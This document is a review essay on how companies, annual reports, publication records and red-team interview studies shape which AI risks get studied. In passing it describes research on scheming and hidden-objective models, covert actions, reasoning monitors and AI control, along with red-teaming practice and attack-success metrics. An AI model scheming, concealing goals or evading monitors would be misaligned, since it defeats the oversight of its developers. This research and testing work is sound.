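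Some of what they found may have little to do with AI. They cite earlier studies of social media companies, whose safety pages also mixed user protection with business interests. If the same style appeared ten years earlier around different products, it probably comes from how large technology companies write in general rather than from the properties of language models.

### What companies tell investors

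American law requires every listed company to file an annual report, the 10-K, with a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies for terms such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024.

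The search was accurate, and only two of the 385 matches that the researchers checked by hand had nothing to do with AI. But a single sentence is enough for a company to count, and the average in 2024 was 2.7. The increase came mostly after 2022, when chatbots became popular, the regulator began to warn companies about their claims on AI, and company lawyers could see what others were writing. A growing hazard, legal pressure and imitation would each produce the same increase. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, which may indicate foresight or a standard paragraph.

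The most common AI risks in these reports are legal and competitive, because companies are required to list risks to investors. A model that gives a customer dangerous advice becomes a risk to investors when the customer can sue. A harm that falls entirely on outsiders and costs the company nothing has no obvious place in the section, however severe it is. Annual reports list competition as a risk because a rival may get ahead, whereas people who study AI risk worry that companies trying to get ahead may neglect safety.

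*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of documents, including policies and sustainability reports as well as annual reports. Its sample is the 100 largest listed companies in the world and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. A language model coded relevant passages against a list of 24 AI risks, and people checked every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Discrimination was acknowledged most often, at 41%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 35%.

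The researchers compared these figures with a survey in which 272 experts rated the risks over three rounds. They found no clear relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. The rank correlation was −0.16, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The estimate is imprecise because there were so few risks to compare. Its 95% interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so the data are compatible with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a weak positive one.

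Over a third of the largest companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, which were among the five risks that the experts rated worst. But none of the 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics (the race to deploy AI at the expense of safety) or the concentration of power in the hands of those who control AI. The selection claim predicts this kind of omission, because a leading AI company that acknowledged either risk would have to describe its own success as part of the danger.

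Commercial interest is probably only part of the reason, though. The auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, who don't sell models, also sets aside economic transformation and other structural effects. A company's list is also related to its real exposure. Among the largest 100 companies, a company was 7.4 percentage points more likely to acknowledge a risk for each additional point of vulnerability that the experts gave its sector on a five-point scale. Companies seem to notice the risks that could hurt them, and investors want to know about those risks too.

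Thirteen of the 100 largest companies train general-purpose models, among them Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment. The order is roughly reversed in the frontier safety frameworks. METR found discrimination in only two of the twelve, while Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver all listed misalignment or loss of control. The two groups of companies overlap but are not identical, and the contrast is too large for a few different members to explain.

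Existing law may explain much of the disagreement between companies and experts. Many countries forbid discrimination in hiring, so lawyers and personnel departments at most large companies already treat it as a category of risk. Only a few AI developers have a department for misalignment. People who study AI risk for a living may also give more weight to the dangers their field has named. The low correlation between the two groups' ratings does not by itself show which group is right.

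The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help fund the MIT group that conducted it. The results are unflattering to large companies, so there is little sign that this funding softened the findings.

A more serious limitation here is that both samples leave out OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company was publicly traded when the two research teams drew their samples, so neither had filed a 10-K, and Saeri and colleagues note that their method excludes both. Findings about Alphabet or Meta may not apply to them, because Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and can describe AI as one risk among many. If OpenAI or Anthropic sells shares to the public, it will have to tell investors which risks are significant to its business, and researchers can then compare that list with the company's own framework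 from the same year.

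## What publication counts and studies of the research community show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared in the samples of annual reports, but both publish research that anyone can count. Such counts show which problems a company's researchers worked on, which may not be clear from its policies. They also allow a comparison with universities, which have no models to sell. If company practice determines which harms get attention, company and university researchers should study different problems.

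### Five companies and six universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington).

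To find the papers on safety and reliability, Strauss and colleagues first searched titles and abstracts for words such as "bias", "risk" and "evaluation", which roughly halved the set. They then used a language model to reject about two-thirds of what was left and sort the remaining 1,178 papers into eight topics, assigning each paper to one topic. They also divided the credit for joint work, so a paper with two authors from OpenAI and two from elsewhere counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

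On this count, 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies published fewer papers, but theirs averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities'. Most of the companies' safety work was on alignment (making models behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation, and both areas grew quickly. The universities gave much more weight to research on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies increasingly study models before deployment and neglect what happens once people use them.

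Some of that result comes from how they defined the topics. One of the eight is called "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every alignment paper counts as work done before deployment, whatever it examines. Several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, ended up under alignment or other headings, although the definition of the post-deployment topic mentions sycophancy. Strauss and colleagues asked two language models how many of the papers on testing dealt substantively with deployed systems. The answers ranged from 15% to 35%, and both models left many papers unclassified. The growth of alignment and testing research appears real, but it is much less clear from the data how far it displaced research on deployed systems.

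Strauss and colleagues partly avoided this problem by searching separately for keywords related to eight areas where they think harm is most likely after release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of these areas. The table shows how many papers mentioned each area, and what share that is of the 1,527 company papers or 3,578 university papers.

| Area | University papers | Share | Company papers | Share |
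|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Accuracy, such as invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 0.4% | 5 | 0.3% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 0.4% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1% |

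The companies and universities differ most on medicine and misinformation. The companies devoted about the same share of their papers to persuasion and sycophancy as the universities did, and twice the share to accuracy. Customers' demand for accurate models explains this pattern better than fear of lawsuits does, because Strauss and colleagues count invented facts and coding errors among the things that companies could be sued over.

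Comparative advantage may explain part of the medical gap. Universities have medical schools and work with hospitals, while companies have computing power and the models themselves. Companies also hold the records of what users ask and how their models answer. Outsiders see very little of this, which may be why even the universities devoted only 6% of their papers to these areas. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open such records to researchers, as one would expect from people who work for the AI Disclosures Project. Doing so would still help to show whether outsiders lack the data or the interest.

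### What companies leave unpublished

A company's papers are the part of its research that it chose to release. For any topic,

published papers = projects on the topic × share of those projects that the company publishes.

Suppose a company runs 30 projects on persuasion and 30 on the inner workings of models, and publishes 5 of the persuasion projects and 25 of the others. Going by its publications, a reader would think the company was five times as interested in the inner workings of models, although it had divided its effort equally.

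There is some evidence of such a filter. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee describes an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He says this also affected which projects people took on, because nobody wants to spend months on something the company will not release. If he is right, the filter reduces both terms in the equation, but this is one person's account of one company. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, which would fit a stricter publication policy, but several universities' output fell as well.

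The count also excludes system cards, so OpenAI's persuasion tests of o1 do not count as research on persuasion here.

Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models as the classifier in different parts of their paper and describe no check of its decisions by people. Even a low error rate matters when a classifier has to reject most of the papers it is given. If it wrongly kept one in twenty of some 3,500 irrelevant papers, about 175 of the final 1,178 would not belong there. Strauss and colleagues also disclose that their citation data lack an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Its 13,000 citations would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters, so the omission makes the companies' influence look smaller than it is.

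### A forecast about what companies would neglect

In an earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined incentives directly and relied more on human judgement, sorting papers by hand and using a language model only as a check. They found 80 papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They corrected the count in September 2024 because an error in their code had left out some papers.

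Most of the papers took one of four approaches. Better use of human feedback in training accounted for 39% of all the papers, and *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to work out from a model's internal numbers how it reaches its answers, for 24%. Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) accounted for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Five other approaches shared the remaining 11 papers. There were no papers on the safety of several AI systems interacting or on *control*, which means limiting the damage a model can do even if it is misaligned.

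Delaney and colleagues then asked what a company would gain from each approach in reputation, in dealing with regulators and in the usefulness of its products. Human feedback helps with all three, because it makes a chatbot more helpful, less likely to insult people and less likely to give illegal advice. Interpretability is harder to explain this way, because customers hardly notice it. Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may explain this better than incentives common to all companies.

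They predicted that three approaches would stay neglected unless governments, universities or philanthropists funded them. One was the safety of interacting systems, where it is hard to say who is at fault for an accident. Another was *safety by design*, the search for a kind of AI that is safer from the start than today's neural networks. They thought this search would take too long to bring a return.

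The third was *model organisms of misalignment*, models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, much as biologists study disease in mice. Delaney and colleagues saw several reasons for a company to avoid this work. The results could alarm the public and give legislators evidence for new rules. A court might more readily find a company negligent if its own experiments had shown how its products could fail. The models are also too simple to teach the company much about improving its products. They allowed that Anthropic, whose researchers had pioneered the approach, might be the one exception and continue regardless.

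That prediction did not hold up well. In March 2025 Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, for which it trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked teams to find it. This fits the exception, but in June 2025 OpenAI published a study in which it trained models on wrong advice in narrow fields and examined why they then misbehaved more widely. So at least two of the three companies were doing work that supposedly went against their interests.

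The forecast was more accurate in other areas. Delaney and colleagues expected more work on honest models and on control if early results were promising. In July 2025, researchers from all three companies joined the UK AI Security Institute in a position paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a new kind of training had cut a model's covert actions about thirtyfold, without eliminating them. Safety by design has found its main support outside the companies. The British government's research agency ARIA had already committed £59 million to one version of it, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to work on another. These examples don't show each area's share of all papers, so they can't replace a new count.

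Delaney and colleagues left the values of staff and managers out of their analysis because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of topics. The failure on model organisms suggests that the omission mattered, though they may instead have misjudged the incentives. Demonstrating that a model can deceive its makers brings a company press coverage, recruits and standing with politicians who worry about AI. Critics who think that talk of danger helps to sell AI would expect companies to publish such demonstrations. But commercial motive would then explain silence and publicity equally well, which is the problem Bloor's symmetry rule exposes.

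### Ideas that are older than the companies

Strauss and colleagues give a second, non-commercial reason for the companies' choice of topics. They argue that alignment and evaluation research both come from the philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. They call this view an ideology and regret its influence. But if they are right about the origin, these topics did not start with the companies' working practices.

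The dates support them on this. According to Wang, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly efficient machines might come to dominate people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and wrote about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly makes itself more capable. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine whose harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips leads to disaster. DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so Wiener and Bostrom were not trying to sell a language model when they raised these concerns.

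The ideas entered the companies by several routes. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks was an important motive for founding all three. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings with their decision to join the field, and in the early 2010s people with such concerns found that DeepMind could offer them more money and research time than a university. Funders also helped, with Coefficient Giving granting OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

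People have moved in both directions between AI developers and outside organisations, so "outside" is a loose description. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, left to found the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew, and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has hired from developers and from funders. An idea that METR proposes and a developer adopts may have circulated inside a company first.

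AI safety methods have more mixed origins than fears about AI do. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out how to train models on human preferences, originally as a safety technique. Control came from Redwood Research, a non-profit. *Unlearning*, which removes knowledge of a subject from a trained model, first attracted interest because European law gives people a right to have their data erased. Researchers later applied it to knowledge about biological weapons.

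Where an idea came from is also a separate question from why a company kept it. The companies took up some imported ideas far more than others. Delaney and colleagues counted 31 papers on human feedback, which improves the product, and two on safety by design. The second category includes *agent foundations*, the attempt to define concepts such as agency mathematically, which was MIRI's main work for years. The companies seem to have selected ideas for their commercial usefulness, but some ideas fail to spread because people who have tried them lose faith in them. MIRI had no product to improve, and it moved away from agent foundations because it no longer expected significant results in time.

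Companies can influence outsiders' choices in turn. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and to grantmakers who share their views. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models at universities, say that students need advisers and funders need people to fund, so academics have reasons to take up the subject. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. A decline in university papers on interpretability over the next few years would be evidence that academics had followed the companies, while the absence of a decline would make Hendrycks's explanation look weaker.

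### How the research community sustains its ideas

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined how such ideas circulate in *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources), the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single community with its own ways of producing knowledge. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise a talk Ahmed gave on the project at Stanford in November 2023. Ahmed identified four places where the community maintains its own terms, basic texts and claims about what people know.

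Researchers discuss their work online on the forum LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, while the organisation 80,000 Hours advises newcomers on careers. The Alignment Forum serves some of the functions of a journal, but its moderators decide who counts as an expert. Transformer reports that working on alignment for a living is not enough to join. A newcomer has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by first posting good material on LessWrong.

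The second is forecasting, in which sites such as Metaculus collect predictions of when AI will reach certain abilities. These predictions give people a reason to do safety research, and when AI progresses faster than predicted, they help recruit more people. Forecasts are also where the community can most easily be proved wrong, because the predicted dates eventually arrive.

The third is research, which Ahmed considers the most important. Much of it comes from developers and from non-profits whose donors belong to the effective altruist movement, though universities increasingly take part. The fourth is prize competitions, which draw in other AI researchers but matter less.

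The study is based mainly on observing the forums, forecasting sites and competitions, which provides good evidence of how ideas spread and who can easily join a discussion. It is weaker evidence that the community is unusual, because the study did not examine a comparable community in the same depth. Particle physicists, for example, also have a specialist vocabulary and favourite texts, and trust some colleagues more than strangers. At the workshop, Ahmed herself suggested that researchers on fairness and accountability could learn from how AI safety had organised itself.

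The article appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) reports the view of the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to constrain what can be said in mainstream computer science publications. The figures from Strauss and colleagues partly support this view, since company papers get far more citations. But they also show a limit to any such constraint, because the six universities published about twice as many safety papers as the five companies, including most of the work on bias.

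Transformer's article describes a narrower problem. Funders and researchers in AI safety live and work close together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and are often friends or partners. They can share results quickly, but they may mistake the agreement of friends for confirmation. The article quotes researchers who see this risk in studies of *scheming*, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Most of those papers come from a small, overlapping group of authors who all expect very capable AI soon. The critics compare these authors with the scientists who, half a century ago, read too much into the signs that apes had learned to make. They take the danger of scheming seriously and ask for stricter experiments. Because their criticism concerns how researchers interpret results, it bears on whether the findings are correct, while a remark about friendships does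 not.

The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is also a central funder of the community. The article is somewhat more credible because it criticises its funder's circle, but it relies on interviews and doesn't measure how insular the field is.

People inside the community mostly answer that speed is worth the drawbacks. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. The independent researcher Alex Altair says that it is much easier to hire someone he knows than to vet a stranger. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who works on AI risk himself, is less sympathetic. He asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. Of the three reasons they gave him, only being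 too busy has much to do with speed. The others were that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to and that they didn't know how to write such papers.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is a more constructive reply. It accepts Ahmed's account of a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and has more influence on policy than its size would suggest. It proposes a code requiring researchers to publish their materials, document their methods and disclose red-teaming results, so that outsiders could check their claims. This would help with errors in published work but do less about which questions get studied, because outsiders could only check work that somebody in the community had chosen to do.

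### Safety papers and ethics papers

If this community is as closed as its critics believe, people who write about AI safety should rarely write with people who write about AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) tests this on more than 6,000 papers by treating authors as points in a network and joint papers as links between them. One of its measures is *homophily*, the fraction of links that connect two authors of the same kind:

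homophily = (safety–safety links + ethics–ethics links) ÷ all links.

Another compares distances. If d(S,E) is the average number of steps from a safety author to an ethics author, and d(S,S) and d(E,E) are the averages within each group, then

separation = d(S,E) − [d(S,S) + d(E,E)] ÷ 2.

For example, if people are four steps apart on average within each group and six steps apart between the groups, the separation is two. A third measure is the fraction of the shortest routes between the groups that pass through a few well-connected people.

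The study found high homophily and only fragile connections between the two groups. The homophily has to be compared with the level expected by chance. If authors chose partners at random and a fraction p of them worked on safety, that level would be about p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% for groups of equal size but 68% if one group has 80% of the authors. The fragile connections are harder to attribute to group size, and they suggest that exchange between the fields could suffer if a few people left.

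Separate authors can still work on the same problem. Delaney and colleagues include robustness because of large-scale risks, but their example is facial recognition that works less well for people of colour, a finding from one of the best-known papers in AI ethics. A model that fails on faces it has rarely seen has a similar weakness to one that fails on an unfamiliar attack. The reading list of *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) includes books on aircraft safety and systems engineering, articles on the safety of medicines, Ahmed's research and the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The field therefore did not get all its ideas from one forum or three companies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who would count work on bias and catastrophe as one field, can point to these overlaps even if the two groups seldom write together.

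Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT took the argument further at the Stanford workshop. He and Simon Zhuang had proved a result about an agent that cares about several things but optimises a measure that omits some of them. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by the agent's own standards. A small example shows why. Suppose someone has 12 units of effort to divide among three goods a, b and c, and the true value is

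ln a + ln b + ln c.

The best division is four units each. A system that measures only ln a + ln b gives six units each to a and b and nothing to c. As c approaches zero, ln c falls without limit, and so does the true value.

Hadfield-Menell then let each good stand for the concern of a different group of people. If a system ignores one group's concern, that group doesn't just miss the benefits but ends up worse off than before. Researchers on fairness have long argued for this conclusion, though the proof comes from technical work on alignment. The conclusion might also apply to a list of dangers, since work on the listed harms may take effort away from the others. Audience members replied that the proof assumes the goods are independent. If c rises whenever a does, for instance because better security against hackers also protects users' privacy, the neglected good may not be harmed.

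Two company projects at the same workshop tested what happens when different people write a model's rules. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four groups marginalised in the United States, and the resulting rules differed in important ways from those developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and proposed new ones. Their list also differed clearly from the company's own, and Anthropic trained one model on each. The models performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

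Both projects are evidence against Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that only academic researchers now pay attention to ethics and bias. They are also direct evidence for the definition claim, because the rules changed when different people wrote them, though the model changed much less than the text. The companies still ran both projects, and in the first, as the audience pointed out, the researchers themselves turned the discussions into rules.

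## Interviews with the people who test AI models

Interviews can show how a tester chose one question over another and what happened to a result that nobody wanted, which papers and published rules do not show. Four studies published between 2023 and 2026 draw on 90 interviews with people who test AI systems or work on AI ethics. Many of the interviewees do red teaming, which is much older than AI and has kept some assumptions from its earlier uses.

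### From war games to chatbots

Micah Zenko's *Red Team* collects seventeen cases of organisations that asked people to act as their opponents, with good or bad results. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) write in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that Zenko traces the idea to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church created the Devil's Advocate to question the case for each proposed saint. In the early nineteenth century, the Prussian army trained officers with a table-top war game. The CyberWire, a computer-security outlet, says that red blocks stood for the enemy in that game and gave red-teaming its name. Gillespie and colleagues say instead that the US military coined the term and that the colour referred to the Soviet Union.

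Armies also used red teams to question their own thinking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recounts that Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions after the Yom Kippur War, and that the US Army founded a school for critical analysis at Fort Leavenworth after intelligence failures in Iraq. A team of this kind can ask whether a plan is worth carrying out, while one that only plays the enemy accepts the plan and looks for ways to defeat it.

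Computer security mostly adopted the practice of playing the enemy. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, an early operating system. *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the definition of a red team from the US standards institute NIST, which still describes people authorised "to emulate a potential adversary's attack". Security work also gave red teaming a fairly clear measure of success, which is whether the intruder gets in, and it often added an opposing "blue team" to defend the system.

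*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed extending red teaming to AI as a defence against people who would misuse it. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies also used the term for trying to get a chatbot to produce hateful, sexual or false content before a customer did. Gillespie and colleagues point out that the categories used in this testing closely resemble those of content moderation on social media. They also warn that platforms which first relied on their own employees to judge content underestimated harms to women and minorities. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it consulted more than 50 outside experts, but most had a background in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the departments that police content. Gillespie and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft Research, base their warning on an analogy with social media, and their essay does not report a study of red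 teams.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) argues that red teaming inherited from the security tradition the idea that harm is something a hostile person does to a system. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which language models gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and harsher criminal judgments than speakers of standard American English. Nobody attacks the model in such a case, so a tester who is thinking about attackers may never test for it. The idea fits biological weapons and cyberattacks much better, because those harms require someone who intends them.

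*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) proposes moving AI red teaming closer to its origins in computer security. It argues that teams that concentrate on the model neglect the ordinary software around it, which an attacker could also exploit. This is compatible with the criticism from Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, since a team could overlook both the database behind a chatbot and the users whose dialect the chatbot treats badly. But a company with money for only one more tester would have to choose between a security engineer and, say, a linguist.

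### Ethics staff and the product launch

Technology companies employed people to work on fairness and similar questions before they had red teams for chatbots. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked on AI ethics in or around such companies. Most said their colleagues were friendly and agreed with their aims. The interviewees' difficulties came from how the companies organised work.

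Product managers controlled time and money, and they cared most about the launch date. They often consulted ethics staff after engineers had trained a model, when changes were expensive. Companies also judged teams by numerical targets such as revenue or monthly users. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that the company would lose more by leaving harmful content alone than by slowing its spread. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this while he was there. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams. Each reorganisation broke up relationships that ethics staff relied on to persuade people.

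These arrangements made it risky to raise a concern. A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company told the interviewers that he left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch. He would then have had to tell people senior to him, with no protection. Ali and colleagues describe all this as a decoupling of policy, practice and results.

The same pressures affected how staff described harms. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes similar tactics, based on 26 interviews conducted in the United States in 2023 with people from eight companies. It found that staff could get action on a problem if they presented it as a matter of regulation or product quality, or if it had already become a public crisis. Other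 problems rarely got priority.

The interviewees had much more control over measuring harms than over reducing them, because changing a product may delay it, while measuring its harms disrupts nobody's plans. One scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Several teams had written taxonomies of harm, partly to decide which of a company's many models to examine first. A taxonomy written for that purpose has to be short, with categories that are easy to rank, whatever the harms are like.

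Missing data could also change what a category meant. A social media company wanted to know whether its product treated demographic groups differently, but it lacked the data to tell which users belonged to which group. Its ethics team instead measured how much experiences varied between individual users. The team thought that reducing this variation would probably help the groups too, and it may have been right. But the missing data had led the company to replace a question about discrimination with one about inequality between users, which is good evidence that organisations shape how concepts are defined.

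Ethics staff have a stake in how these meetings are described. A product manager might say that the ethics staff asked for an open-ended delay and could not say what would satisfy them. Ali and colleagues also interviewed four people outside ethics work. One, a director, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. His answer supports the ethics staff's account, but it comes from only one interview.

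In both studies, most interviewees also had no authority to stop a launch. Several developers have since adopted frontier safety frameworks, so the older interviews are poor evidence of how much power their safety staff have now. They are more useful for explaining why staff wanted numbers and thresholds.

### Testers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. Five were red teamers employed by technology companies, three were engineers who did red teaming on top of their main job, and one was a product manager. Two worked for firms that test other companies' systems, five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert on crisis management. More than half had under a year's experience.

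Testers from the outside firms described their job as standing in for hackers and looking for security flaws. A company employee said that he was "not here just to attack or steal information" but to see how both systems and users reacted. The crisis expert compared the work to content moderation done in advance. University researchers had more freedom to choose their methods, and one was interested in writing adaptable ethical principles into a model. These differences match the interviewees' employers fairly closely, but only two interviewees came from testing firms, so personal background could explain the differences equally well.

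The clearest case of an organisation setting the limits of a test comes from a large social media platform, whose AI system writes comments under users' posts. The company divided a list of sensitive keywords among a team of four. They met to coordinate, but one member said that their discussions stayed within the assigned words and had no broader goal, and no one was responsible for harms that did not involve a listed word. The crisis expert tested a government-developed chatbot in a similar way. He received a list of four to five thousand terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

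These lists support the selection claim, but in the crisis expert's case the selection began with the state. A company that tests for forbidden words may be following the law, whatever its staff think is dangerous. Speaking frankly about the commercial side, an engineer at an online retailer said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it would not be the least compliant in AI safety but would "aim to be the second least". Ren and colleagues call this attitude "mediocracy", meaning doing just enough to avoid punishment.

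They use *organisational resistance* for cases in which a company rejects findings that would force it to change. Eleven interviewees said red teaming started only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes started just before release. One tester from an outside firm had worked on weather-prediction software. His team first made the system produce false disaster reports with some entertaining details, which the managers thought might be useful for publicity. The team then got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI. The defenders, or blue team, could not repair the flaw, which lay in the system's design. The managers angrily ordered the attacks to stop, and the tester said, "They want the blue team to win."

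If the company later reported that its system had withstood testing, the report would be misleading because of how people had handled the evidence, which is the sort of fault the truth claim requires. But Ren and colleagues do not say what the company reported, and they had only the tester's side. They also attribute the anger to "leadership" in one place and to clients in another. The difference matters because a client may have good reason to stop a contractor who is interfering with working equipment, especially once the contractor has proved the point.

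They use *organisational inertia* to mean testing that finds little because of how a company has arranged it. A university researcher said that testers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for the flaws those colleagues expect. The crisis expert's manager told his team to use their imagination and skip any method already described online, saying engineers would have fixed it. New attacks are worth looking for, but under this rule nobody checks whether the earlier fixes worked.

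Red teamers also tended to have low status. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and on another the whole red team was four part-time interns. One of the two women in the study said her managers gradually gave women all the testing for AI-generated pornography after men had complained about its effect on them or left. Few of the employers offered psychological support. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that organisations owe red teamers this support as a matter of workplace safety. High turnover would also affect the tests, because testers who leave take their knowledge of how a system fails with them.

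Most of what Ren and colleagues describe could happen in any software company, because managers dislike expensive discoveries just before a launch. Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming earlier and involving users. This would help with design choices, such as the back door, but testers cannot find out what a model will say before it is trained.

### How researchers build a set of attacks

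Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied an earlier stage, the making of the prompts that many testers use. They interviewed 22 people in eight countries who had built or reused sets of prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. Fifteen were PhD students and one was still at school. According to the interviewers, these people define risk when they decide what red teaming is, when they assemble the prompts, and when they judge the model's answers.

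On what red teaming is, twenty of the 22 treated it as a search. The possible prompts are practically endless, and the task is to find ones that break the model. They cared about covering as much of this space as possible and about the *attack success rate*:

attack success rate = prompts that produce a harmful answer ÷ all prompts tried.

The other two treated red teaming as classification, with the labels fixed in advance. They measured how well they could detect hate speech or texts that contradicted themselves.

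Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to disciplinary training. People from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, are used to solving search problems, and people who study language processing are used to sorting texts. This explanation is plausible, but their figures support it only weakly. Fourteen of the 22 participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning. Most of the language specialists must therefore have seen red teaming as a search too. All 22 had a background in computer science, so the study cannot show how a nurse or a lawyer would have defined the task.

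How participants assembled their prompts is stronger evidence that categories pass from one group to another. Ten participants reused existing collections, along with the definitions of harm in them. One popular collection, AdvBench, counts an answer as harmful if it violates the model's safety constraints, so the test would leave out any harm for which the developer has set no constraint. Another participant used OpenAI's moderation tool and then Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to filter conversations, so two developers' definitions determined which examples an outside researcher kept.

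The researchers had sensible reasons for this. Reusing a collection lets them compare their results with earlier ones, and one participant's competition produced two million conversations, more than anyone could read. Some also corrected the collections they reused. One removed about 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with the labels. Those who built their own sets also had to choose what to include. A participant studying stigma kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

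Most of the testers found judging the answers harder than they had expected. A model may refuse a request and then fulfil it two sentences later. It may also answer a question about bombs with instructions that would never work, and testers disagreed about whether to count this as harm. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that testers construct harmfulness through such choices. This is true of the label, but whether a recipe for poison gas works depends on chemistry, and one participant said that a professional would have to check it. None of the 22 participants had worked on red teaming with anyone outside computer science.

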